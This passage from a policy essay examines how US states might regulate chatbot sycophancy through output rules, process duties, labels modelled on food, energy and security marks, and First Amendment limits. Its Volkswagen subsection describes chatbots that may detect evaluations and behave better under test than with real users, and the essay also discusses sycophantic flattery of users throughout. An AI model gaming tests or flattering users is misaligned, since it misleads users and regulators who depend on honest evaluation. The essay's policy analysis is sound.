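If a court counted every bad reply as a violation, an operator under an output rule with New York's maximum penalty of $25,000 could owe $2.5 million a day, or about $913 million a year. No attorney general is likely to seek that much from a careful company, but the company would have to rely on the attorney general's restraint. Halving the error rate, which might be difficult and expensive, would still leave a maximum of more than $450 million a year.

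The attorney general would also struggle to find the violations. With the same error rates as before, the automated grader would correctly flag 90 replies each day and wrongly flag almost 50,000, so only about one flagged reply in 560 would be a real violation. Officials would probably depend on complaints and screenshots instead, and could end up pursuing the companies with the most embarrassing examples rather than those with the worst chatbots.

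Under a process duty, the operator would owe nothing for these replies if it had taken reasonable measures to prevent them. If it had been negligent, it could still owe $150 million for a violation that reached 30,000 children, at California's maximum of $5,000 per child. But a company can reduce its liability under this duty by testing carefully and fixing the problems it finds.

As with audits, a company can comply with a process duty on paper without making its chatbot less sycophantic. The law should require the company to act on bad results and allow a regulator to run its own tests. Even with good records, a company whose chatbot flatters in one reply in 20 should find it hard to argue that its measures are reasonable.

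Output rules make more sense for replies that can do grave harm on their own, such as encouraging suicide, than for undeserved compliments, which rarely do grave harm individually.

### Long conversations, other languages and updates

Some sycophancy develops too gradually to show up in a test of single replies. A chatbot might say that a business plan will probably lose money, call it "risky" ten replies later, and eventually say that it "could work with the right marketing". No single reply is a clear reversal, but the user has gotten the chatbot to drop its warning without offering any new facts. To catch this, a grader would have to compare the beginning of the conversation with the end.

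Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, because people probably argue more about subjects on which chatbots already tend to agree. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) takes its method from engineering, where a beam that holds one weight may fail under a sustained load. It reports 7,800 tests involving debates, false assumptions or ethical questions, and cautions against benchmarks that rely on a single judge. A good test would therefore include some conversations with dozens of replies and use more than one judge.

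Long conversations also make an output rule harsher. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being sycophantic, about 39% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one sycophantic reply. New York's law applies to behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so the heaviest users would be the most likely to encounter a violation even if the chance per reply never rose.

A regulator can't simply translate an English test into other languages. Japanese and Korean build respect for the listener into ordinary grammar, so a grader that treated deference as sycophancy could flag a normal answer. Customs about praise differ too. Native speakers would need to write some of the conversations and measure the grader's errors separately in each language. A regulator could reasonably start with factual mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because they are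 mistakes in every language.

An update to a chatbot can make its score out of date. If the grader is a language model and its developer updates it, the score could also change even though the chatbot's behaviour has not. The laboratory should keep using one version of the grader for as long as it can. Before switching, it should run both versions on a fixed set of replies that people have already judged.

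### Training to the test

Once a score affects sales or fines, developers will train their chatbots to raise it. Keeping the test questions secret stops a chatbot from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model was still substantially sycophantic in personal advice when tested with ELEPHANT. Developers may have improved how models handle factual disputes, which are easy to test, while leaving personal advice about as flattering as before.

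A chatbot could also do well on a simple sycophancy test by becoming stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would do much better on such a test, but it also accepted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggested answer was correct in half the questions, so Opus 5 often refused a good correction.

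Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. Models told not to defer to users deferred less, but they also became less willing to accept information from reliable sources. Across the four advanced models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

A fair test should therefore include users who are right. In half the conversations, the user would dispute a correct answer without giving a reason, and in the other half, the user would correct a mistake and give good evidence. A chatbot that never changed its answer would score 100% on the first half and zero on the second, while one that always gave in would do the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the laboratory should require a pass on each half.

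Tests of personal advice need similar pairs. A chatbot could pass a test of only bad business plans by criticizing everything. If a quarter of the plans were good, it would also have to recognize those.

### Traits that are easier to specify

Claims to be human are much easier to test for than flattery. The tester knows the right answer in advance, and it is the same for every chatbot and every user. A laboratory could ask a chatbot "Are you a real person?" in hundreds of ways, including late in long conversations, and count the false answers.

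Graders should make far fewer mistakes as a result. Suppose a grader again catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable replies. If 2% of 10,000 replies break the rule, it flags about 190, and 180 of those (about 95%) are real violations, compared with 27% for the sycophancy grader.

California's law covers a chatbot "claiming" to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, while New York's covers replies "suggesting" that it is human, alive or has human emotions. "I am a 30-year-old nurse" breaks both rules, but "I'm happy to help" might suggest an emotion without seriously claiming one. The word "claiming" is easier to enforce and restricts less ordinary conversation. A court also doesn't have to decide whether an AI system could be conscious, because the rule concerns only what the chatbot tells the user.

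Other parts of California's list are nearly as concrete. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hide their use of it, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain their relationship. A grader can usually recognize these behaviors from the transcript, without judging whether an essay is good or a confession is brave. The same rules would be workable for adults, with exceptions for fiction and role-play the user requested.

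Abandoning a correct answer is only slightly harder to specify, because testers can choose questions with known answers. Unearned praise is harder, though testers can use work with flaws that several experts have identified. Excessive warmth is the hardest, because people disagree about how much is too much, and each may be right about what they want.

### Wording that a regulator could enforce

New York's flattery ban is enforceable against a chatbot that regularly calls careless homework brilliant, but it gives operators too little guidance about ordinary encouragement or factual agreement. The attorney general could clarify it without a new statute, because the law authorizes any rules needed to carry it out and enforce it. A rule could define flattery as praise that the work or conduct clearly doesn't warrant, and define sycophancy to include endorsing a false claim the chatbot would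 otherwise correct.

The attorney general could also treat flattery as a "design feature" only if it appears repeatedly in tests. This would fit the statute's focus on the features an operator provides. A court might still reject that reading because of the words "at any point", so amending the statute would be safer.

California's wording is easier to enforce because it requires operators to take reasonable measures. The state's required risk assessment would provide some of the evidence. Operators must describe how they evaluated the harms that the law covers, cite the public benchmarks they consulted, and explain why if they relied only on those benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution against training models just to score well on known tests. The legislature should explicitly extend the requirement to flattery, which is not itself a listed harm, and to agreement with false claims, which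 the present wording omits.

For adults who use general-purpose chatbots, a legislature could require operators to take reasonable measures, including tests before each major update, to prevent a chatbot from:

- abandoning a correct factual answer when the user objects without giving evidence or an argument;
- endorsing a user's work or plan without mentioning a serious flaw that the chatbot identifies when a stranger is the author;
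- endorsing work or a plan with a serious flaw that a panel of qualified people has identified in advance.

The third item is necessary because a chatbot that flatters everyone's work equally would satisfy the second. The legislature should leave the test conversations and pass marks to a technical body that can revise them.

Pass marks also need a margin for chance. If a chatbot points out the main flaw in 90% of bad business plans on average, a test with 500 plans will usually produce a score between about 87% and 93%. With a pass mark of 90%, the chatbot could pass one week and fail the next without changing. The laboratory should treat scores in that range as inconclusive and test more plans before anyone imposes a penalty.

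These rules would leave out most of what makes a chatbot seem warm or cold. They would also miss some sycophancy, such as consoling a user a little too readily after every quarrel. Researchers can measure that tendency and publish the results, but experts don't yet agree on it closely enough for a regulator to fine anyone.

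## What product labelling law shows

A nutrition label gives buyers a measurement and leaves them to decide how to act on it. A regulator could similarly publish measurements of the kinds of sycophancy that researchers can measure but that experts don't agree on closely enough to punish. Governments have also set recipes for products, graded products from A to G, and awarded marks to those that pass a test. These rules have had mixed results, and the recipes, which most resemble a persona mandate, have fared worst.

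### Recipes for food

A standard of identity is a legal recipe that a company must follow to sell a product under a given name. Congress authorized these standards in 1938, after enforcement against "imitation" foods failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Issues Associated with FDA Standards of Identity*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or anyone who petitions it, proposes a recipe that would "promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers". Members of the public can object and demand a hearing before the recipe becomes final.

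Setting a food standard can be slow, as the dispute over peanut butter shows. According to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, the agency announced in 1959 that a survey had found some makers cutting the peanut content by as much as 20% and substituting cheaper oils. The FDA proposed a minimum of 95% peanuts, but many customers liked peanut butter that was sweeter and easier to spread, so in 1961 the agency lowered its proposal to 90%. The makers of Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan then joined the dispute. The public hearing alone took 20 weeks and filled nearly 8,000 pages of transcript, although the companies' positions differed by only 3 percentage points.

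The hearings on peanut butter ended in March 1966, and the rule requiring it to be at least 90% peanuts took effect on May 3, 1971, 12 years after the first proposal, according to Mental Floss' *Why Midcentury Lawyers Spent 12 Years Arguing About Peanut Butter*. Companies could still sell a product with fewer peanuts, but only under another name, such as "peanut spread".

The standard achieved its purpose. An American who buys a jar of peanut butter gets at least 90% peanuts without having to read the label. But for years, makers of standardized foods only had to list the optional ingredients, so shoppers knew less about these foods than about foods with no standard.

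Mandated recipes also blocked improvements. In an early dispute over adding vitamins, FDA historians note, a court ruled that manufacturers had to follow the formula or stop enriching their foods. When the three big brands developed lower-fat peanut butters in 1994, the FDA told them to call the products spreads or petition for a new standard. Crawford (2026) reports in *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods* that the agency did not finalize a rule allowing salt substitutes in 139 standardized foods until October 2026. Most of the old recipes required or permitted salt but not substitutes, while the FDA was asking the same manufacturers to help cut Americans' sodium intake by 20%.

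In July 2025 the FDA announced plans to revoke 52 of its standard recipes for foods. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that many "may even stifle innovation". Eleven, for canned fruits and vegetables that no company still made, ended on September 22, 2025, according to FDA's *Revocation of Food Standards for 11 Products Not Currently Sold* (2025). The other 41 revocations, covering 18 dairy products and 23 other foods, were only proposals. Keller and Heckman's *2026 Regulatory Agenda Released* (2026), which summarizes the government's July 2026 plans, mentions no final rule on them and lists revocations for some bakery products and frozen peas as proposed rules.

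A mandated default personality would have the same weaknesses, and they would probably be worse. Default personalities change so quickly that the ones under review would be replaced long before a 12-year proceeding ended. Inspectors can weigh peanuts, but they could also disagree about whether the tone of a reply was neutral.

A standard of identity is less restrictive than a persona mandate, though, in that it controls only a name. A legislature could copy that feature by reserving a term such as "candid mode" for settings that pass a test of candour. Developers could still offer any other personality under a different name.

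### Nutrition labels

Since 1994, US law has required most packaged foods to carry a panel listing calories, fat, sodium and other nutrients in a fixed format. The FDA's historians call the panel "the most widely read standard in American history".

A label like this can lead shoppers to choose different products or manufacturers to change what they put in. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) separated these effects in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, which pooled 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and elsewhere. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers cut artificial trans fat by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%, but they did not significantly change total calories or saturated fat. Only a handful of the studies looked at manufacturers, and labels were not the only cause of the trans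 fat reduction, because bans and lawsuits were also pushing manufacturers to remove it at the time.

Chile went further in 2016 by requiring black warning signs on the front of packages high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Taillie and colleagues (2020) estimated that households bought 23.7% less of the drinks that qualified for a warning than expected from earlier trends. Reyes and colleagues (2020) studied how manufacturers responded and found that the share of products exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%. The law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, which probably explains part of the change in purchases.

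In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, a study of Chilean breakfast cereals, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that the cereals shoppers abandoned were mostly ones they had wrongly thought healthy. This is encouraging for a chatbot label, since people who think a chatbot's praise is sincere are making a similar mistake. They also found that many manufacturers reformulated their cereals to fall just below the limit that triggered a warning label.

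A chatbot label would matter more for its effect on developers than on users, because most users keep the default tone and few would look up a score. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 20% of conversations about personal decisions. If a label persuades 5% of its users to switch to a rival that does so in 10%, the average across all the original users falls only to 19.5%. If the developer is embarrassed by the label and cuts the rate to 15%, all the chatbot's users benefit, including those who have never heard of the label.

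Chile's experience also suggests how developers might respond badly to a labelling rule. If chatbots that flatter in more than 10% of conversations had to carry a warning, many would end up at 9.9%. Printing the actual figure would give developers a reason to keep lowering it. Some Chilean manufacturers replaced sugar with sweeteners, which needed no warning, and a developer could similarly replace praise with questions that keep the user talking.

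The United States has been slower to put nutrition information on the front of packages. Morrison Foerster's *Summer So Far* (2026) lists a compulsory front-of-package label among the final rules the FDA was still planning in July 2026.

### Energy grades

Shops in the EU have had to display energy labels on fridges and other appliances since the 1990s. A standard test measures how much electricity an appliance uses, and the result determines its grade, originally from A to G. According to the European Commission, about two thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A.

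The EU responded by adding A+, A++ and A+++ above A. By 2017, more than 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold had one of these grades. A+ had become the lowest grade that a manufacturer could give most new fridges, even though it sounded excellent. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) had already found in an experiment that television buyers gave less weight to efficiency when the label used plus signs than when it ran from A to G.

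On March 1, 2021, the EU went back to a plain A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and left the top class almost empty. The same fridge could go from A+++ to C. EU law now provides for another rescaling when 30% of the units sold reach class A, or half reach A or B, if further technical progress is likely.

Chatbots graded for sycophancy would probably reach the top grades faster than other labelled products, since a developer can retrain a model in weeks. The body in charge would need to set a rule at the start for rescaling the grades. It should also publish the underlying figures, so that users can tell whether a chatbot's grade fell because the chatbot got worse or because the scale changed.

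The EU's label for vacuum cleaners failed for a different reason. Its tests used machines with empty dust containers, although a vacuum cleaner can lose suction as it fills. The manufacturer Dyson sued, and in November 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the labelling rules because the tests did not reflect normal use. A chatbot test that used only opening questions would have much the same fault, because it would miss how the chatbot behaves in long conversations.

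### Security marks for connected devices

A buyer can't see whether a baby monitor is easy to hack, just as a user can't see how a developer trained a chatbot. Singapore has labelled the security of connected devices since 2020. Its label has one to four stars, and each extra star requires more rigorous testing, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label.

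The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which must meet the first level's requirements for unique default passwords, software updates and a process for handling vulnerabilities. Singapore plans to raise the minimum for home routers to the second level, which also requires secure communications and data storage, by the end of 2027, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). The ministry considers the first level too weak against more sophisticated attacks. In 2025, a global operation found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers.

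A government could treat chatbots the same way, with a voluntary scale for most behaviour and a compulsory minimum for the most dangerous behaviour. It could raise that minimum as testing improves. Other countries could accept the results. Since January 2026, the United Kingdom has accepted Singapore's label as proof of compliance with British product security law, under an agreement described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. Such schemes can also end, as Finland's did in July 2025.

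It is harder to tell whether Singapore's label makes people safer. An account of the scheme in Cybersecurity Magazine describes tracking the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels, and public awareness. None of these shows whether attackers break into labelled devices less often. Similarly, a count of certified chatbots would not show whether users get better advice.

The US equivalent, the Cyber Trust Mark, is not yet in shops. The Biden administration announced this voluntary label in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the scheme in June 2025 because of concerns about the Chinese ties of its lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions. UL stepped down that December, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports. In April 2026, the FCC chose a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, as the replacement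 and confirmed that the scheme would get no federal money (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

At the end of October 2026, the security requirements, test methods and public registry were still unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The commissioner in charge hopes to see labels on products in 2027. The FCC has declined to protect participating companies from lawsuits, so a manufacturer that displays the mark could be sued over its security claims. Few companies would seek a voluntary chatbot certificate if it brought similar risks and no clear advantage.

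The FCC is considering how long a Cyber Trust Mark certification should last. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a stakeholder committee recommended five years, but the bureau responsible prefers three because threats change quickly. Three years would be far too long for a chatbot, whose developer may replace the model several times in that period. The mark's QR code is a better feature to copy. It links to information such as how long the manufacturer will provide security support, and a chatbot's label could link to a page updated with each new version.

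### What a label needs in order to work

The better labels depended on four conditions:

- inspectors could measure the quantity on the label;
- the product stayed the same after the test;
- the test resembled ordinary use;
- a regulator could obtain samples and check them.

Trans fat met all four conditions. A laboratory could measure the fat in one packet of biscuits and expect about the same amount in the next.

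General-purpose chatbots meet the first condition for a few traits, such as giving up correct answers under pressure, but they do badly on stability. Developers release updates and may also run trials in which two people get different versions on the same day. Memory makes the differences larger, since a chatbot may adapt to what each user has told it. A label would therefore have to name the version, the date and the settings.

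Sampling is easier because a regulator can open ordinary accounts and hold thousands of conversations at modest cost, without asking the developer for anything. It is harder to make sure that the developer treats these conversations the same as everyone else's.

#### The diesel emissions scandal

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesel cars on public roads with equipment that measured their emissions. Two of the cars emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on most routes, although they had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.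 From 2017, the EU required road tests for new models in addition to laboratory tests.

A chatbot developer could cheat in the same way, for example by giving known testers a stricter system prompt. A chatbot might also behave differently under test without anyone planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A chatbot trained on many artificial business plans might therefore correct the laboratory's test plan but flatter a real shopkeeper about a real one.

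The equivalent of a road test would be to compare the laboratory's results with results from conversations that real users have donated. A large gap would show that the label was unreliable, whatever the cause. The law should reserve its heaviest penalties for developers who deliberately detect tests, because that is fraud, and proving it requires no judgment about how much praise is too much.

### A draft label

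A label for a chatbot's default personality could fit on one screen. The entries below are invented, and the last column shows which lines a laboratory could fill in now.

| Line on the label | Example entry | Measurable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and conditions | Version 4.1, default settings, adult account, English, tested March 3, 2027 | Yes |
| Remembers earlier conversations by default | Yes | Yes |
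| Says it is an AI when a user sincerely asks | 998 times in 1,000 | Yes |
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects without a reason | 12 times in 100 | Yes |
| Accepts a correction that comes with good evidence | 93 times in 100 | Yes |
| Extra marks for an essay when the user claims to be its author | 0.8 out of 10 | Yes |
| Fails to mention the main flaw in a bad plan | 15 times in 100 | Partly, because experts must first agree on the flaw |
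| Withdraws a sound warning during a long conversation | 22 times in 100 | Partly, because most tests use simulated users |
| Urges the user to stay after a goodbye | 4 times in 100 | Partly, because behaviour may change after months of use |
| Tone | Warm and informal | Partly, because readers can describe it but have no common scale |
| Effect on users' decisions and relationships after a year | Unknown | No |

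The measurable lines on the label would still need a margin of error. The lines on objections and corrections should also appear together, so that readers don't mistake stubbornness for candour.

Eleven lines are too many for most people. The first screen could show only how often the chatbot abandons correct answers and how often it overlooks a serious flaw, with the rest one click away. Journalists and rival companies would read the full version, and their attention might influence developers more than ordinary users' would. The "unknown" entry should stay until someone runs a long enough trial, so that readers don't mistake a good laboratory score for proof that a chatbot is good for people.

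### Is there a better direction for a personality?

A fridge that keeps food equally cold with less electricity is better for everyone, but a warmer chatbot may be comforting to one user and cloying to another. This is a serious objection to grading a whole personality from A to G, because officials would have to decide how much warmth deserves an A.

That objection is much weaker against a label that reports separate traits. Nutrition panels already list quantities that some people want more of and others want less of. An underweight patient may want more calories and a dieter fewer, and the same number is useful to both. The tone line could likewise describe a chatbot's tone without giving it a colour or a grade.

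For other lines on the label, nearly everyone would agree which result is better. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of a solvent doesn't want the answer to change because they sounded annoyed. Even people who enjoy encouragement have reason to want to be told that their business plan leaves out rent. A regulator could grade these lines, as long as the tests also include users who are right and plans that are good.

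Some adults will prefer a flattering chatbot, and a label would help them find one. They are entitled to that choice, but a label could increase flattery if developers advertised high scores as a sign of kindness. Ridicule made OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update, which suggests that most developers would rather not be known for flattery, though a score only slightly worse than their rivals' might not embarrass them.

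## Would such rules violate freedom of speech?

A compulsory label makes a company publish something it might prefer to leave out, while a flattery ban keeps its chatbot from saying something users might like to hear. In the United States, either could violate the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A court hearing a challenge would work through four questions:

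1. Is a chatbot's reply speech, and if so, whose?
2. Does the rule depend on what someone says, or force someone to speak?
3. How strong a justification does the state therefore need?
4. Does it have one?

Courts have not even settled whether AI has speech rights, according to CJR's *Does AI have speech rights?*, so predicting whether they would uphold personality rules partly means guessing how judges will think of chatbots.

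### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following months of conversations with its characters. The company argued that courts protect exchanges with video game characters and should protect these conversations too. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the negligence and product liability claims proceed. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that this left the company defending a right to hear something that might not be speech. The case settled in January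 2026, according to the legal site Lawfare, so no higher court will review the ruling.

Developers get their best argument from *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had tried to limit how large social media platforms remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024, but its majority reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide what to show. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that AI companies make the same kind of choice when they select training data, set training goals and design guardrails. On this view, Anthropic's constitution for Claude is an editorial policy, and the personality it produces is Anthropic's expression.

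The *Moody* majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards set by the platform. The reward signal that OpenAI based on thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 worked somewhat similarly. A developer may therefore have a strong free-speech claim for a character it designed from written principles but a weak one for flattery that grew out of users' clicks. To defend the flattery, OpenAI would also have to claim as its message a trait that its own Model Spec discourages. EPIC advised Maryland legislators in March 2026 that states are legally safest when they regulate harmful outputs that operators are unlikely to claim as their own, such as encouragement of suicide.

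Users have a separate right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. An adult who enjoys a flattering chatbot could rely on the same right, even if OpenAI said it had not intended the flattery.

Lawfare describes a growing body of scholarship that treats a language model's output as nobody's speech. This view has some merit, since nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT will tell a given user. But accepting it would give governments a great deal of power. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that governments could ban chatbots that criticize them. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many outputs are protected speech. There seems to be about an 80% chance that most judges will agree, if only for the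 sake of the people who read the replies.

Pending cases may settle the matter. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She disputes OpenAI's free speech defence.

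In September 2026, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes but did not decide the First Amendment question, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. A month later, an appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This temporary block, in a case about images, doesn't show how the court would treat chatbot conversations.

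### Content and viewpoint

A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which requires the state to show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to most restrictions on advertising and to many content-neutral rules. This test requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest.

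A flattery ban is content-based because an official has to read a reply to know whether it flatters. California's duty to take reasonable measures against excessive praise is easier to comply with than a ban, but it is content-based for the same reason.

AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as categories of speech with little or no protection. Neither flattery nor ordinary falsehood is on the list. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so a state can't ban a chatbot from agreeing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon merely because the claim is false. A state can still restrict fraud and false advertising.

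A rule that favours one side of a question is even harder to defend in court than a rule about a subject. The most important recent decision is *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors (treatment meant to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity). According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Chiles on March 31, 2026, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the law let counsellors affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. The Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was only regulating professional conduct.

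*Chiles* treats conversation with a licensed counsellor as speech when it is the whole treatment, so a state will struggle to argue that similar conversation with ChatGPT is merely a product feature. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable" (quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS ruling dooms conversion therapy ban*). That may be too pessimistic, since the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes that the Court still recognizes an exception for fraud, which could cover a chatbot falsely presented as a licensed therapist.

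A challenger would say that New York's flattery ban also favors some opinions over others, because it lets a chatbot tell a 15-year-old that an essay is weak but not that it is magnificent. New York could answer that the ban targets exaggeration and allows honest praise. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" supports that answer better than New York's unqualified "flattery" does.

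A legislature could do better still by barring chatbots from both hiding serious flaws and inventing them. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority in *Chiles* but wrote that a more viewpoint-neutral law might raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Such a rule would still be content-based, but it would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

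Bans on claiming consciousness have a similar weakness. A chatbot's claim to be a 30-year-old nurse is false, but philosophers dispute whether a chatbot might be conscious, and both state laws let chatbots tell minors only that they are not.

### When the state can require a disclosure

The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, so courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a state dictates a message. *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case from 1985, created the main exception. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. Under the resulting test, a state may compel a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception,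 and isn't unduly burdensome.

The Court showed the limits of that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The lenient test didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. A second notice, which said only that a centre was unlicensed, also failed, because California hadn't shown a need for it and had made it too burdensome. For example, a centre with a two-word billboard would have had to add 29 words from the government, in as many as 13 languages.

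A disclosure about a chatbot should therefore be short and state something about that chatbot that a tester can verify. "This chatbot abandoned a correct answer 12 times in 100" could qualify, but a general warning such as "Chatbots can harm your relationships" probably could not.

### The fight over social media warnings

Colorado's 2024 law on social media would have required platforms to give users under 18 a broader message, about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A platform could design its own way to deliver it or use a pop-up, which would appear after an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and return at least every half hour. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, with each consumer counted separately.

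The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Reddit and YouTube, sued. Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement before it took effect, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated November 6. Martínez reasoned in four steps:

1. The relevant speech was the warning itself, not the platform's business as a whole.
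2. The warning wasn't commercial. It was no advertisement, it concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and companies had no economic motive for giving it.
3. The lenient *Zauderer* test therefore didn't apply, and strict scrutiny did.
4. Colorado had a compelling interest in protecting children, but it could have encouraged companies to warn them voluntarily or warned them itself.

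Letting companies choose their own wording didn't save the law, because they still had to deliver Colorado's message.

The second step is open to criticism because hardly any company has an economic motive to warn customers about its product. The lawyer in *Zauderer* did not want to mention court costs either. If economic motive mattered much, few compulsory warnings would qualify for the lenient test. The point about particular products is stronger, but a chatbot label would meet it by reporting on one named version.

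Colorado appealed, arguing that the law belonged to a long tradition of giving consumers reliable information, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support. But the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) reports that NetChoice compared the law to compulsory warnings on book jackets.

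The appeals court will not decide between them, because Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's notice *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). The foundation had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The injunction stands, but a trial judge's reasoning doesn't bind other courts.

NetChoice has also sued other states, including Minnesota and New York, over compulsory labels. Minnesota's warning would appear to every user, including adults, at each visit. NetChoice calls the law overbroad and vague in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Hoggard (2026) reports in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that the law is on hold during the case. Minnesota's attorney general replies that there is little risk of chilling speech (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label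 Mandate*, 2026).

In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law requiring warning labels on social media (Bloomberg Law, *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, 2025). NetChoice sued New York over the law on November 13, 2026. According to Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), the law would force websites to display messages written by the state. If so, the required wording would leave companies less freedom than Colorado's did.

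That suit doesn't concern New York's chatbot law. NetChoice lists no challenge to that law among its cases, though someone else could bring one. Martínez ruled less than two months before Colorado's warnings were due to start, so a challenge to the chatbot law around its start date of January 1, 2027, would not be unusual.

#### A problem for risk assessments

Martínez relied partly on a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. California had required online businesses to report on how their data practices might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risks. The Ninth Circuit found that the reporting rule forced companies to give subjective opinions about harmful content and was likely to fail strict scrutiny.

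SB 1119's risk assessments look uncomfortably similar, since operators must assess severe psychological harm to children. California can argue that a chatbot company is examining its own product, while a social media company is judging what other people post. This difference is real but may not be enough. A law would be safer if it required companies to run specified tests and report the numbers, without requiring their opinion about what is harmful.

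### Is personality just product design?

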